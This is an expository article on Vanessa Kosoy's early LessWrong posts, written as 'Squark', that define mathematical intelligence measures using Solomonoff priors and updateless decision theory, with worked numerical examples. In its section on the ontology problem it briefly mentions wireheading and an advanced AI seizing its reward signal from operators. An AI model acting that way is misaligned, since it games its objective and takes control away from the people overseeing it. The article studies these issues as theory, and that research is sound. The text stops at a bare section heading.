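# Vanessa Kosoy's early LessWrong posts as "Squark": measuring intelligence with updateless decision theory

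## The standard mathematical measure of intelligence and Kosoy's objections to it

Vanessa Kosoy is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Between 2013 and 2015, Kosoy wrote under the name Squark on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, and confirmed owning the account in a later comment. In the Squark posts, Kosoy tries to define mathematically how intelligent a program is when the computer running it is part of the universe it has to reason about. The first post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, appeared in 2013, and a sequel on 19 April of that year gave a different account of how the agent came to exist. Kosoy posted *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* on 21 February 2014 and a revised definition on 8 March, labeling the two measures UIM 1.0 and UIM 2.0, for "updateless intelligence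 metric". *Identity and quining in UDT*, from 2015, is about how an agent should identify itself in the world.

The posts grew out of Kosoy's dissatisfaction with an existing measure, the work of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from informal definitions of human intelligence and condense them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They formalize this with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can be any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or probabilities for it. The total reward over the whole run cannot exceed 1, so Legg and Hutter don't have to choose a discount rate for future rewards. They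 write V(π, μ) for the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ.

There are infinitely many environments, so a plain average over them is not available. Legg and Hutter use the Solomonoff prior, a probability distribution over computable hypotheses that turns Occam's razor into numbers. Write each environment as a computer program, and give a program of L bits a weight of about 2^-L. A bit has two possible values, so every extra bit halves the weight. With K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that produces μ, the score of an agent is

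Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards.

Suppose only two environments existed, a short one with a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8, and a long one with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. Agent A does well in the short environment and badly in the long one, while agent B is mediocre in the short environment and perfect in the long one.

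| | Reward in the short environment (weight 0.125) | Reward in the long environment (weight 0.03125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.103 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.069 |

B collects more raw reward, 1.3 against 0.9, but scores clearly lower because a perfect run in the long environment counts for no more than a reward of 0.25 in the short one. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score for the same reason. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations and acts at random a tenth of the time.

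The ranking depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a language that needed 5 bits for A's favourite environment and 3 bits for B's, B would win by 0.134 to 0.0375. Legg and Hutter answer that switching from one universal language to another adds at most a constant to any program's length, the length of a translator, and that this constant is small for reasonable languages. That is more reassuring for long programs than for short ones, which carry most of the weight, and in the toy case a difference of two bits reversed the result.

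The agent with the highest score is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts with the Solomonoff prior over environments, updates the weights as observations come in, and picks each action to maximize expected reward under the updated weights. No computer can run AIXI, because none can compute the prior exactly. Orseau and Ring (2012) write in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real agent built to this design "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

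### Five problems

Kosoy first generalizes the measure slightly, so that an agent's utility can be any function of its actions and observations, not just a sum of rewards. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* then lists five faults: efficiency, duality, ontology, degeneracy and verifiability. Kosoy describes degeneracy and verifiability as personal observations, and credits the name "ontology problem" to the LessWrong user pengvado.

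Kosoy's simplest objection is that the formula ignores efficiency. An agent that searches the entire game tree of chess before its opening move scores as well as one that finds the same moves in a second. Kosoy considers the solution straightforward and credits it to Orseau and Ring. It is to choose a fixed machine that emits an action and reads an observation once per cycle, and to score the programs that can be loaded into it. If a program is still computing when a cycle ends, the machine emits an action anyway, and that action counts as the program's. One can then look for the most intelligent program of at most n bits, though Kosoy suspects that finding it is uncomputable in general.

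Duality, also called the anvil problem, is a more fundamental objection. The agent in Legg and Hutter's framework is outside its environment and exchanges messages with it, and nothing in the environment can alter or destroy the agent. Kosoy calls this picture Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. If such an agent controlled a robot and considered dropping an anvil on the robot's processor, it would expect to keep receiving observations after the anvil landed, because each of its hypotheses is a program that continues to send them.

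The framework allows a partial answer, because some environments give no further reward once the anvil has fallen, and an agent that gives these enough weight has a reason to avoid anvils. But that weight would have to come from the prior or from indirect evidence, since an agent cannot learn from its own destruction. Damage short of destruction is a worse problem, because under the formula the agent always acts on a complete and true record of its past, so no environment can scramble its memory or rewrite its code. LessWrong calls the missing alternative naturalized induction, meaning inductive reasoning by an agent that treats itself as a physical part of the universe. A commenter on Kosoy's post listed seven papers that build on Legg and Hutter's work, several of them about finding a better distribution over environments. Kosoy replied that none of them seemed to tackle duality.

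The ontology problem concerns which goals an agent can have. If utility depends only on actions and observations, a cleaning robot whose utility rises with each camera image of a tidy room does best by taping a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. This is usually called wireheading. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* adds that an advanced AI built on reinforcement learning would tend to seize the reward signal from its operators. One would like to define utility in terms of the room itself, but the environments in the sum are arbitrary programs with no common vocabulary, so "the room" refers to nothing in most of them.

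Allowing the utility function to vary introduces degenerate cases. If the utility function equals 1 whatever happens, every agent is optimal, and even a program that does nothing gets the maximum intelligence score. Legg and Hutter's measure includes a similar case, an intricate environment that gives full reward regardless of the agent's actions. That case has little effect on their measure because it is one term in a sum over many environments with different reward rules. When a single utility function applies everywhere, there are no other reward rules to offset a degenerate one. Kosoy describes the problem as only superficially absent from the original version, and suggests that it might make sense to ask whether an agent is intelligent without specifying its goals in advance.

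Kosoy's argument about verifiability starts from the fact that human intelligence came from natural selection, which can favour a trait only if it can in effect measure it with nature's limited computing resources. The Legg-Hutter score falls far short of this requirement because the Solomonoff prior limits how long a program is but not how long it runs. A program of a few dozen bits can run for longer than the stars will last. Anyone who estimated an agent's score by testing it in randomly drawn environments would eventually draw such a program. Kosoy points to the busy beaver function, the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run, which grows faster than any computable function and makes the average simulation time absurdly long.

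Kosoy considers that this argument could fail if the correct measure is easy to compute but finding an agent that scores at the human level is infeasible. Anthropic selection would then explain evolution's success, since observers exist only where the unlikely search succeeded. In that case, nobody could build an AI without using the human brain as some kind of template, and a physical bound might rule out an "AI foom", or runaway self-improvement.

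Kosoy's inference from evolution to an easily computed measure of intelligence looks weaker than she suggests. The same commenter observed that humans evolved to handle the environments that have existed on Earth, not arbitrary ones. Selection depended on reproductive success in those environments, so it did not require anything close to an average over all computable worlds. The argument still supports a more modest objection, that a measure nobody can even approximate is a poor description of anything found in nature.

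### Putting the agent inside the environment

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had challenged duality in stages a year before Kosoy. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and overwrite both, while an outside oracle still does the agent's computation. Even at this stage, for any agent there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to an agent with that code and 1 to every other agent. No agent can therefore match every other agent's performance in all environments, even in the long run.

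Then they remove the oracle, and the environment itself computes the agent. All that is left of the agent is a string of bits that changes from step to step under the environment's rule, ρ. Its value, in simplified notation, is

V(past) = Σ ρ(next | past) × [γ × u(past, next) + V(past, next)]

The sum runs over every state the string could take next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ is a weight that varies from step to step so that the total stays finite. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value among those up to some fixed length.

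Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules about their neighbours. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and one pattern inside the patch is its "heart". Utility is 1 at every step on which the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial patch learns to dodge them. The agent has no action or observation channel, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may become unclear after the first step. It can die, its thinking uses the environment's time and space, and its utility function can refer to any cell on the grid.

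Kosoy accepts the move but calls the framework "too general if we don't impose any constraints on ρ". Kosoy later explained why the plain Solomonoff prior, an obvious choice for ρ, does not work. What a program does depends on the machine that runs it. Across all computable universes, the same string of bits will play chess in one, list prime numbers in another and do nothing in most, so a programmer who assumes nothing about the hardware has no grounds for preferring one string to another.

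Orseau and Ring were aware of this. They suggest biasing a universal distribution with whatever relevant knowledge people have, and they admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They don't explain how to do the biasing. Kosoy's quasi-Solomonoff prior is an attempt at a method, and it favours universes that obey a given model of the agent's hardware for a time.

### Writing a program as a decision

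If the environment computes the agent, it is hard to say that the agent chooses anything. Orseau and Ring attribute genuine choice to the processes that determine the initial program, such as its programmers. Kosoy builds on this idea by treating the program as a decision, made by someone typing code into a robot or, loosely speaking, by evolution determining the DNA of *Homo sapiens*. A program is then intelligent if writing it would be a good decision, but decision theories disagree about what makes a decision good.

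Newcomb's problem is the standard illustration of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a superintelligence called Omega that sets down two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B, and Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the player would take only box B. Omega has been right on all 100 occasions observed so far, and we will assume that its accuracy is 99%.

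Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the player's taking it. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only box B. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, treating the act as if something outside the situation had set it. Omega has already filled the boxes, so taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the chance that box B holds the million. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, which usually yields $1,000.

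Updateless decision theory (UDT) comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009. Dai considers a decision algorithm that knows its own source code. He treats the world as a program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places, and that may also contain other programs bound to give the same output. The algorithm works out how the whole world-program would turn out for each answer it could return, then returns the answer with the best result. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction and the player's act both depend on the algorithm's output, so UDT takes only box B.

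EDT gives the same advice as UDT here, but the two differ in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin and, on tails, asks for $100. On heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Agents following EDT or CDT still refuse to pay once they have seen tails, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand, according to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*. A UDT agent pays because it picks the policy that is best by its prior and never discards the heads branch.

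Dai acknowledged that the theory lacked two things. First, it needs a way to turn preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which is close to what Kosoy calls the ontology problem. Second, it needs a treatment of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had the resources to work out. These facts include the output of one's own algorithm and the result of Omega's computation when it predicts that output. Dai used a placeholder for handling logical uncertainty, called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and anyone who wants to turn UDT into a formula for intelligence has to replace it with actual mathematics.

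## The 2013 measures: a prior that includes the agent's hardware

All of these decision theories need a probability distribution over the universes where the decision might take place, and Kosoy began with that. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes a universe as a sequence of states, one per time step, each coded as a whole number. A state might record a computer's memory and everything around it, or the cells of a grid like the Game of Life, provided only finitely many cells are filled. The agent is a feature of the state at some moment, such as the contents of part of the computer's memory.

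Under the plain Solomonoff prior, a programmer cannot know what the hardware will do with a given string of bits, so Kosoy supplies a model, D, that includes at least the hardware's rules. She then updates the Solomonoff prior as if someone had watched the universe follow D for t steps, which gives the quasi-Solomonoff prior. A larger t means more evidence for D. She leaves D uncertain because an agent that was certain of its model would have no use for inductive reasoning.

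### Three kinds of model

The details depend on how much D specifies. A constraint model only sorts changes of state into admissible and inadmissible ones. In Kosoy's minimal example, D contains the rules of a computer and lets the computer's input register change in any way. The new prior is the Solomonoff prior conditional on every change up to time t being admissible.

Suppose there are three candidate universes. The first has a 3-bit program and breaks the computer's rules at step 2. The second has a 10-bit program and always obeys them. The third has an 11-bit program and obeys them until step 50, when the computer burns out. Under the plain Solomonoff prior, the first universe is 128 times as probable as the second. Setting t = 10 excludes the first universe, which leaves the second with a probability of 2/3 and the third with 1/3. An agent created at step 10 would therefore account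 for a possible burnout, which AIXI cannot represent.

A complete model gives a probability for every possible next state. D governs the first t steps, after which the Solomonoff prior extrapolates from what has happened. A complete model can describe much more than a computer. If it describes a room, the utility function can refer to the room itself rather than to camera images of it. This is Kosoy's answer to the ontology problem.

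A dynamics model D gives probabilities for the next state based on a fixed number of preceding states, but it doesn't specify how the universe began. Kosoy imagines two universes, one drawn from the Solomonoff prior and the other run by D from the same opening states, and keeps only the cases where they agree up to time t. In effect, this multiplies the Solomonoff weight of each history by the probability that D assigns to its first t steps. Suppose D gives each step of history A a probability of 0.9 and each step of history B 0.5, but B's program is five bits shorter, so B starts with 32 times the weight of A. Over ten steps, the probability D assigns to A is about 357 times the probability it assigns to B, so A ends up about 11 times as probable as B.

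### The choice of reference machine

The reader who listed the papers on Legg and Hutter's measure also objected that an agent's score depends heavily on the distribution of environments. In support, the reader quoted Legg and Veness (2011), *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which turns the measure into a practical test by sampling random programs. Legg and Veness point out that there is no canonical reference machine, the universal computer whose programs determine the weights. A machine that resembles the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments made of lists, because their programs are short, while one like Prolog favours environments with logical rules. Their test behaved sensibly on the one simple machine they tried and on minor variants of it, which they acknowledge is a single data point. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple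 machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

Kosoy replied that the quasi-Solomonoff prior solves the problem "rather elegantly". She argued that the influence of the reference machine vanishes among very long programs, and that a complex D restricts the prior to universes with long programs. She advised putting as much knowledge as possible into D and keeping the reference machine as simple as possible. She preferred lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation, to a Turing machine.

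Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the Legg-Hutter score. They take the first action that AIXI would choose and define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. They then choose a new reference machine that assigns this environment a weight of, say, 0.999, leaving 0.001 for all the usual environments. On this machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The usual programs need to be only about ten bits longer on the new machine, so scores can differ this much even when a short program translates between the two machines. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine makes it almost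 the most intelligent.

These theorems are about Cartesian agents, but they still count against Kosoy's reply. The trap operates through the input register and never breaks the rules of the hardware. It also gives no sign until the agent acts, so t steps of normal hardware behaviour are no evidence against it. A D that described the agent's surroundings in detail would help more, and so would ruling out contrived reference machines.

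### One measure for each decision theory

With a prior, Kosoy can score the decision to write a particular program Q, and each decision theory gives its own measure of Q's intelligence.

The EDT measure is the expected utility of the universe conditional on its containing Q:

I_EDT(Q) = E(U | the agent's program is Q)

Here U is the utility of the whole history, and the expectation uses the quasi-Solomonoff prior. For the CDT measure, Kosoy imagines a "divine intervention" that writes Q into the computer at time t regardless of what happened before. The measure is the expected utility after this intervention, computed without updating on Q's existence.

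In the April sequel, Kosoy illustrates a flaw in the EDT measure by imagining pink unicorns that are especially fond of some program Q. Universes with unicorns have very high utility and usually contain Q, though Q does little useful. Suppose unicorn worlds have a prior probability of 0.01 and a utility of 1, and all other worlds have a utility of 0.1. Q arises with probability 0.9 in unicorn worlds and 0.001 elsewhere. Conditioning on Q's existence then raises the probability of unicorns from 0.01 to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00099), or about 0.90. The EDT score is therefore about 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.91. Under the CDT measure, the probability of unicorns stays at 0.01, and the score is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11.

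For comparison, we can add a program that really is useful. It raises the utility of ordinary worlds to 0.3 and is equally likely to arise with or without unicorns.

| | EDT score | CDT score |
|---|---|---|
| Program that unicorns like | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Useful program | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The EDT measure ranks the unicorns' favourite first by a wide margin. The CDT measure gets the order right but has other faults. If a predictor filled Newcomb's boxes before time t, based on a forecast of the agent's program, the CDT measure favours a program that takes both boxes, because the intervention changes the program but not the contents of the boxes. Kosoy adds that an agent built to this standard could deduce nothing about the universe from its own design. Even if it found that its design was intricate, it could not infer that a designer existed, because by assumption the intervention could have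 produced any program in any universe.

### The first UDT measure

Kosoy's first alternative was a version of UDT. The Solomonoff prior in effect picks a random program R, which serves as the laws of physics, and a list of random numbers fixes the outcome of every chance event. R and the random numbers determine the whole history, including Q, the program the agent runs. A predictor with unlimited time could work out Q, but one with limited time might not.

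Kosoy defines two predictors of utility, each the most accurate possible (by least squares) among programs that always finish within time T. One receives R and the random numbers, and the other receives Q as well. She then measures how much receiving Q raises the estimate of utility. If T is very short, neither predictor can use its input, and both might estimate 0.3. If T is very long, both can work out everything and might estimate 0.7. At some intermediate T, the first may still estimate 0.3 while the second, which only has to work out the consequences of Q, estimates 0.7, a gain of 0.4. Kosoy writes T* for the value of T at which the gain is largest. She uses this method in place of the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai had left as a placeholder, with limited computing time representing logical uncertainty.

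She decided that comparing this gain across programs made little sense, so she didn't use it as a score. Instead she called Q maximally intelligent if it is the best program to have, judged with T* of computing time, given that the universe is the kind that produces Q.

Kosoy did not prove that any program meets this condition, and she had no satisfactory way to grade programs that fall short of this ideal. The problems of degeneracy and verifiability also remained unsolved. To address verifiability, she considered replacing the Solomonoff prior with the closest distribution that allows efficient induction, but she was not convinced this was conceptually correct. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* she called this first use of UDT "unsatisfactory".

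### The metatickle measure

The April sequel tries to repair the EDT measure instead. Kosoy argues that Q should not count as evidence for unicorns, because programmers who build an AI know that they made it. D could include a model of the programmer, but that seemed impractical, so she assumes a generic process, O, that optimizes for intelligence. Orseau and Ring had asked which environments most probably generated a given intelligent agent but left the question open, and Kosoy builds an answer into the prior.

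She named the measure after the "metatickle" defence of EDT, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. In one example, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, while gum protects the throat. EDT seems to advise against chewing gum, because chewing it is evidence of having the gene. But an agent who notices the craving (the "tickle") already has that evidence, and chewing adds nothing to it. In the "meta" version, agents who cannot observe their own motives treat a tentative decision as the evidence, then reconsider until the decision is stable. In Kosoy's measure, knowing about O plays a similar part, since O already explains why the program is the way it is.

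A number β represents O's power as an optimizer. The metatickle prior adjusts the quasi-Solomonoff weight of each candidate physics R according to β and the average intelligence of the agents that R produces. The intelligence of Q is its expected utility conditional on Q under this adjusted prior. The definition is circular because the prior depends on the same intelligence measure it is used to define. Kosoy defined the measure as a solution to the resulting equation. She suggested that a fixed-point theorem might show whether a solution exists and is unique, but she had not attempted to show this. She also sketched a version for several agents with different utility functions, in which the coupled equations define a game.

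Kosoy expected the unicorn effect to disappear as β goes to infinity, because an explanation of a highly intelligent program that involves no real optimizer would be too complex to keep much weight. The numerical example shows that the effect need not disappear. If the only possible worlds are the two kinds described above, unicorn worlds mostly produce a program that already scores high, so the adjustment makes them even more probable. Kosoy's argument depends on there being simpler universes in which an optimizer produces the same program without unicorns, and she gives no proof that these would dominate.

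In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when the predictor, called Ω in these posts, fills the boxes. If Ω fills them after the agent exists, by examining the finished program, a program that takes only the opaque box gets the million and scores higher on the metatickle measure. If Ω fills them beforehand, by modelling O, a program that takes both boxes scores higher. Suppose O reliably produces two-boxers. Ω then leaves the opaque box empty, and a one-boxer that appeared by a fluke would get nothing, since Ω could not foresee the fluke. It would be unstable for O to reliably produce one-boxers, because the opaque box would be full and a two-boxer that appeared by a fluke would collect $1,001,000 and score higher.

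Kosoy defends two-boxing in this case by arguing that O's purpose is to maximize intelligence, not utility. She points out that a different Ω might pay only unintelligent agents, and nobody would find it paradoxical that those agents earned more. This resembles the usual defence of CDT, that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Critics of that defence answer that the predictor rewards a decision, however the player reached it. Kosoy replies that this answer fails here because Q is itself O's final decision. That seems to help the critics, since Ω would then be responding to a decision, which they consider fair to reward.

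### Inferring a person's utility function

The April sequel ends with a proposal for finding out what a person values. Building a strong AI means finding the best agent for a given utility function. Kosoy suggests running the definition backwards by starting with an existing agent, a person called Alice, and looking for the utility function that a process would have had to optimize to produce her. The prior gives more weight to utility functions with shorter programs. Kosoy updates it on the evidence that a process of power β produced Alice, then averages the candidate utility functions, weighted by their updated probabilities.

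Suppose there are two candidates, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. An optimizer for the first would produce someone like Alice with probability 0.02, and an optimizer for the second with probability 0.06. The products are 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.0025 and 0.03125 × 0.06 = 0.0019, so the simpler function gets 57% of the weight and the other gets 43%. Kosoy notes that the average might not converge over infinitely many candidates, and suggests allowing only utilities between 0 and 1.

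Kosoy was unsure how to choose β. An infinite value would treat Alice as pursuing her values perfectly, so every lapse of memory would count as something she wanted. If β is too small, almost any utility function is compatible with Alice, and her existence reveals little about what she values. Kosoy tentatively proposed putting a Solomonoff-type prior on β too. A harder problem is that natural selection produced human beings, and it favoured reproduction. Running the definition backwards from Alice could therefore recover a utility function for spreading genes, which may have little to do with what Alice wants.

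## The 2014 measures: intelligence as the value of deciding to build the agent

The 2013 posts lacked a satisfactory treatment of logical uncertainty and a way to grade programs that fall short of the ideal. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* offers both. Kosoy again treats a program as a decision, but now she scores every program by the value of deciding to install it. She describes the decision problem as "what should I program into my robot?"

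### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An updateless agent has to compare what would happen under each answer it might give, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Kosoy worked out a way to assign these probabilities, then found that the LessWrong user Benja had already proposed essentially the same one.

The method starts from a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. A fair coin toss labels each statement in the system true or false. If the labels contain a contradiction no longer than a fixed limit, all the coins are tossed again. A statement's probability is the share of surviving labelings in which it is true. Kosoy calls the limit the "depth of analysis", and a greater depth represents more computing resources.

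The three statements Y, "Y implies X" and X have eight possible labelings as true or false. If the analysis is only deep enough to rule out the labeling in which Y and "Y implies X" are true and X is false, seven labelings remain. X is true in four of them, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 4/7. As the depth increases, the probability of any statement with a proof eventually reaches 1, and the probability of any statement with a disproof reaches 0. A statement longer than the depth limit stays at 1/2, because no contradiction within the limit can contain it.

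Kosoy also needs expected values for numbers such as utilities. She writes the number in binary, multiplies the probability that each digit is 1 by the digit's place value, and adds up the results. If the analysis proves that the first digit after the point is 1 and leaves all the others at a probability of 1/2, the expected value is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

To value a possible answer, Kosoy assumes that the algorithm gives it and computes expected utility at the greatest depth that does not yet refute the assumption. Beyond that depth the values become unreliable, because anything follows from a false assumption. For example, an agent that had proved it would leave a $10 note on the table could also prove that taking the note would be a disaster. LessWrong calls this the 5-and-10 problem. In a simple model of Newcomb's problem, short proofs establish the payoff of each answer, but only a long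 proof establishes which answer the algorithm gives, so stopping between the two depths produces the correct values. A reader asked whether stopping there has good properties in general, and Kosoy could only reply that it works in simple examples.

### The first updateless measure, UIM 1.0

The prior also changes. In 2013, a universe that broke the constraints of the hardware model before step t dropped out altogether. UIM 1.0 replaces this cutoff with a gradual penalty. A hypothesis H is a program that generates a history of the universe, and its weight is

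QS(H) = 2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

The program is L(H) bits long, and its universe obeys the innate model N (the assumed description of the agent's hardware) for t(H) steps. The parameter t is how long the designer expects N to hold. The first factor is the ordinary Solomonoff weight. The second is close to 0 if the universe stops obeying N much sooner than t, and equals 1 if it never stops.

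| | Weight at t = 10 | Weight at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-bit hypothesis that breaks N after one step | 9.3 × 10^-5 | 9.8 × 10^-10 |
| 20-bit hypothesis that never breaks N | 9.5 × 10^-7 | 9.5 × 10^-7 |

The short hypothesis is favored by about 97 to 1 at t = 10, and the other hypothesis is favored by about 980 to 1 at t = 1,000,000. The two are equal at a t of about 1,000.

A reader worried about this kind of short hypothesis. The hypothesis that the universe is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on would break N almost at once, but its program is so short that it might dominate the true hypothesis indefinitely. Kosoy answered that the agent can eliminate false hypotheses as it gathers data, and that t has to be large for the agent to function at all. A large enough t suppresses even the simplest hypotheses that break N early.

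The table supports that reply, but a large t has a drawback. Each extra bit in the true hypothesis doubles the t needed to put it ahead, so a true hypothesis 100 bits longer than its rival needs a t of about 10^30. At that setting, a universe where the hardware fails after a million steps keeps only about 10^-24 of its Solomonoff weight. The agent would be almost certain that its hardware will not fail within a million steps, which undermines the reason for putting the agent inside the universe.

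Kosoy conjectured that above a critical value of t, an agent can use what it knows to learn more, while below it the agent trusts its own mind too little to deduce anything. Intelligence scores would change abruptly at this value, as matter does at a phase transition. Kosoy gave no derivation. The odds in the example shift smoothly, so a sharp threshold would have to come from the feedback between knowledge and further learning.

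With these weights, the intelligence of a program Q0 is

I(Q0) = E_QS( E_max( U(Y(H)) | Q(Y(H)) = Q0 ) )

Y(H) is the history that H generates, and U is the utility of that history, between 0 and 1. Q extracts the agent's program from the history, for instance from the computer's memory at step 0. The condition after the bar is that H produces Q0. E_max is the logical expected value under that assumption, computed at the greatest depth at which the assumption is not refuted. E_QS is the weighted average of these values over all hypotheses.

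The outer average does not treat Q0's existence as evidence about which universe is real. In the pink unicorn example, the unicorns' favourite program therefore scores as low as it does under the CDT measure. But UIM 1.0 doesn't insert the program from outside the universe. If a short proof connects a predictor's forecast to the program that H produces, assuming that H produces a one-boxing program also means assuming that the box is full. The measure can therefore avoid the EDT measure's error without recommending two-boxing.

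AIXI, the agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, has a compact description, but Kosoy found no such description of the program that scores highest on her measure. That program's computations happen inside the universe, where they take time and have side effects. She argued that the best program would not conclude that it was a Boltzmann brain, a mind that random fluctuations assemble for a moment. Specifying where in a universe such a mind appears takes many bits, so hypotheses in which the program is one get little weight.

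### Convergence and bridging laws

Readers asked whether the logical probabilities converge as the depth of analysis increases. Kosoy guessed that if a system can prove that each individual number has some property, the probability that all numbers have it should approach 1, even if the general statement is unprovable. A commenter objected, citing a theorem by Will Sawin. Under some plausible conditions, the theorem states, a computable method that comes to believe every true statement of the form "all n have this property" will come to disbelieve some true statements of the form "for every n there is an m". Sawin and Abram Demski later published the result for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organization, which announced it in *New report* (2014).

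The same commenter doubted that Benja's probabilities converge, because infinitely many statements could serve as Y, and each could again raise the probability of X from 1/2 to about 0.57. Someone replied that if no axiom mentions X, every labeling with X true has a matching one with X false, so the probability should stay at 1/2. The original example doesn't settle this. A slightly deeper analysis also rules out labelings in which "Y implies X" is false even though X is true or Y is false. That leaves four labelings, two of them with X true, so the probability of X is 1/2 again.

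A later LessWrong post, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, gives a more rigorous argument for divergence. Learning that A implies B tends to lower one's belief in A and raise one's belief in B, so someone who chooses which implications to reveal can push a probability arbitrarily far in either direction. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, devised by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation and converges. Kosoy considered convergence unimportant for UIM 1.0 as long as the utility function is computable, because a deep enough analysis then determines each of its digits.

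The reader who had raised the problem of short hypotheses came to think the real problem was a lack of "bridging laws", the rules that connect a physical theory to what an agent observes. Suppose N describes the world as classical particles. Quantum mechanics describes it differently, so it seems to break N immediately, and the formula gives it a weight of 0. Kosoy replied in the comments on *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* that H has to generate the universe as it appears in N's terms. The right hypothesis would combine quantum mechanics with an account of how it produces classical behaviour at large scales, and would obey N for a long time. The length of H then includes the bridging laws, so complicated laws lower its weight.

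### Separating the ideal universe from the physical one

Two weeks after publishing UIM 1.0, Kosoy listed four faults in it, including the difficulty of determining the right value of t. Shifting the prior toward N is also a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. The measure has difficulty, too, with versions of counterfactual mugging in which the agent doesn't exist in the other branch, because N assumes that it does.

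Her remaining objection was that an agent that discovers a small, early violation of N loses all grounds for trusting its own mind, which in effect puts it in the position of a Boltzmann brain. For example, N might describe the agent as a human brain down to the level of particle physics. If the agent then found out that it was a computer simulation accurate only to the level of molecules, it would have no basis for trusting its own reasoning.

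UIM 2.0 addresses these faults by using two universes. N holds without exception in an "ideal" universe, where no anvil can damage the agent. The agent's utility depends on a separate physical universe, which may break N or contain no agent at all. The formula is

I_U(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ]

T, which previously stood for computing time, is now a random program that generates the ideal universe X, drawn from the Solomonoff prior restricted to programs that obey N. D, previously a hardware model, is now a random program that generates the physical universe Y, drawn from the unrestricted Solomonoff prior. Q reads the agent's program from the ideal universe, and q is the program under test. E_L is a logical expected value, computed assuming that the ideal universe produces q.

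The two universes do not physically interact. Kosoy thinks of T as the decision algorithm of a precursor, which is whatever creates the agent, such as a programmer. The process that programs a real robot may carry out roughly the same computation as T. If so, assuming that T outputs q gives information about which program ends up in the robot. Suppose physical universes with such a robot have a total weight of 0.2, their utility is 0.9 if the robot runs q, and all other universes have a utility of 0.5. Then q scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. A program that yields a utility of only 0.3 in the robot's universes scores 0.46. This difference in scores depends on logical links between two independently drawn programs, and Kosoy does not show that such links are common enough for the measure to separate good programs from bad ones.

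The method for logical probability also differs, and comes from the LessWrong user cousin_it. It encodes proofs as strings of bits and gives a proof of n bits a weight of 2^-n. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the proofs for it, divided by the total weight of all proofs for or against it. If a statement has one 10-bit proof for it and one 13-bit proof against it, its probability is 2^-10 / (2^-10 + 2^-13) = 8/9.

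Proofs on both sides can exist because the assumption about T is usually false. If T doesn't produce q, one can prove that producing q would lead to any utility, but only by way of a proof that T doesn't produce q. Kosoy's method relies on these indirect proofs usually being long, so that direct proofs of what q would do get most of the weight. UIM 2.0 therefore needs no cutoff in depth.

### Utility functions for every universe

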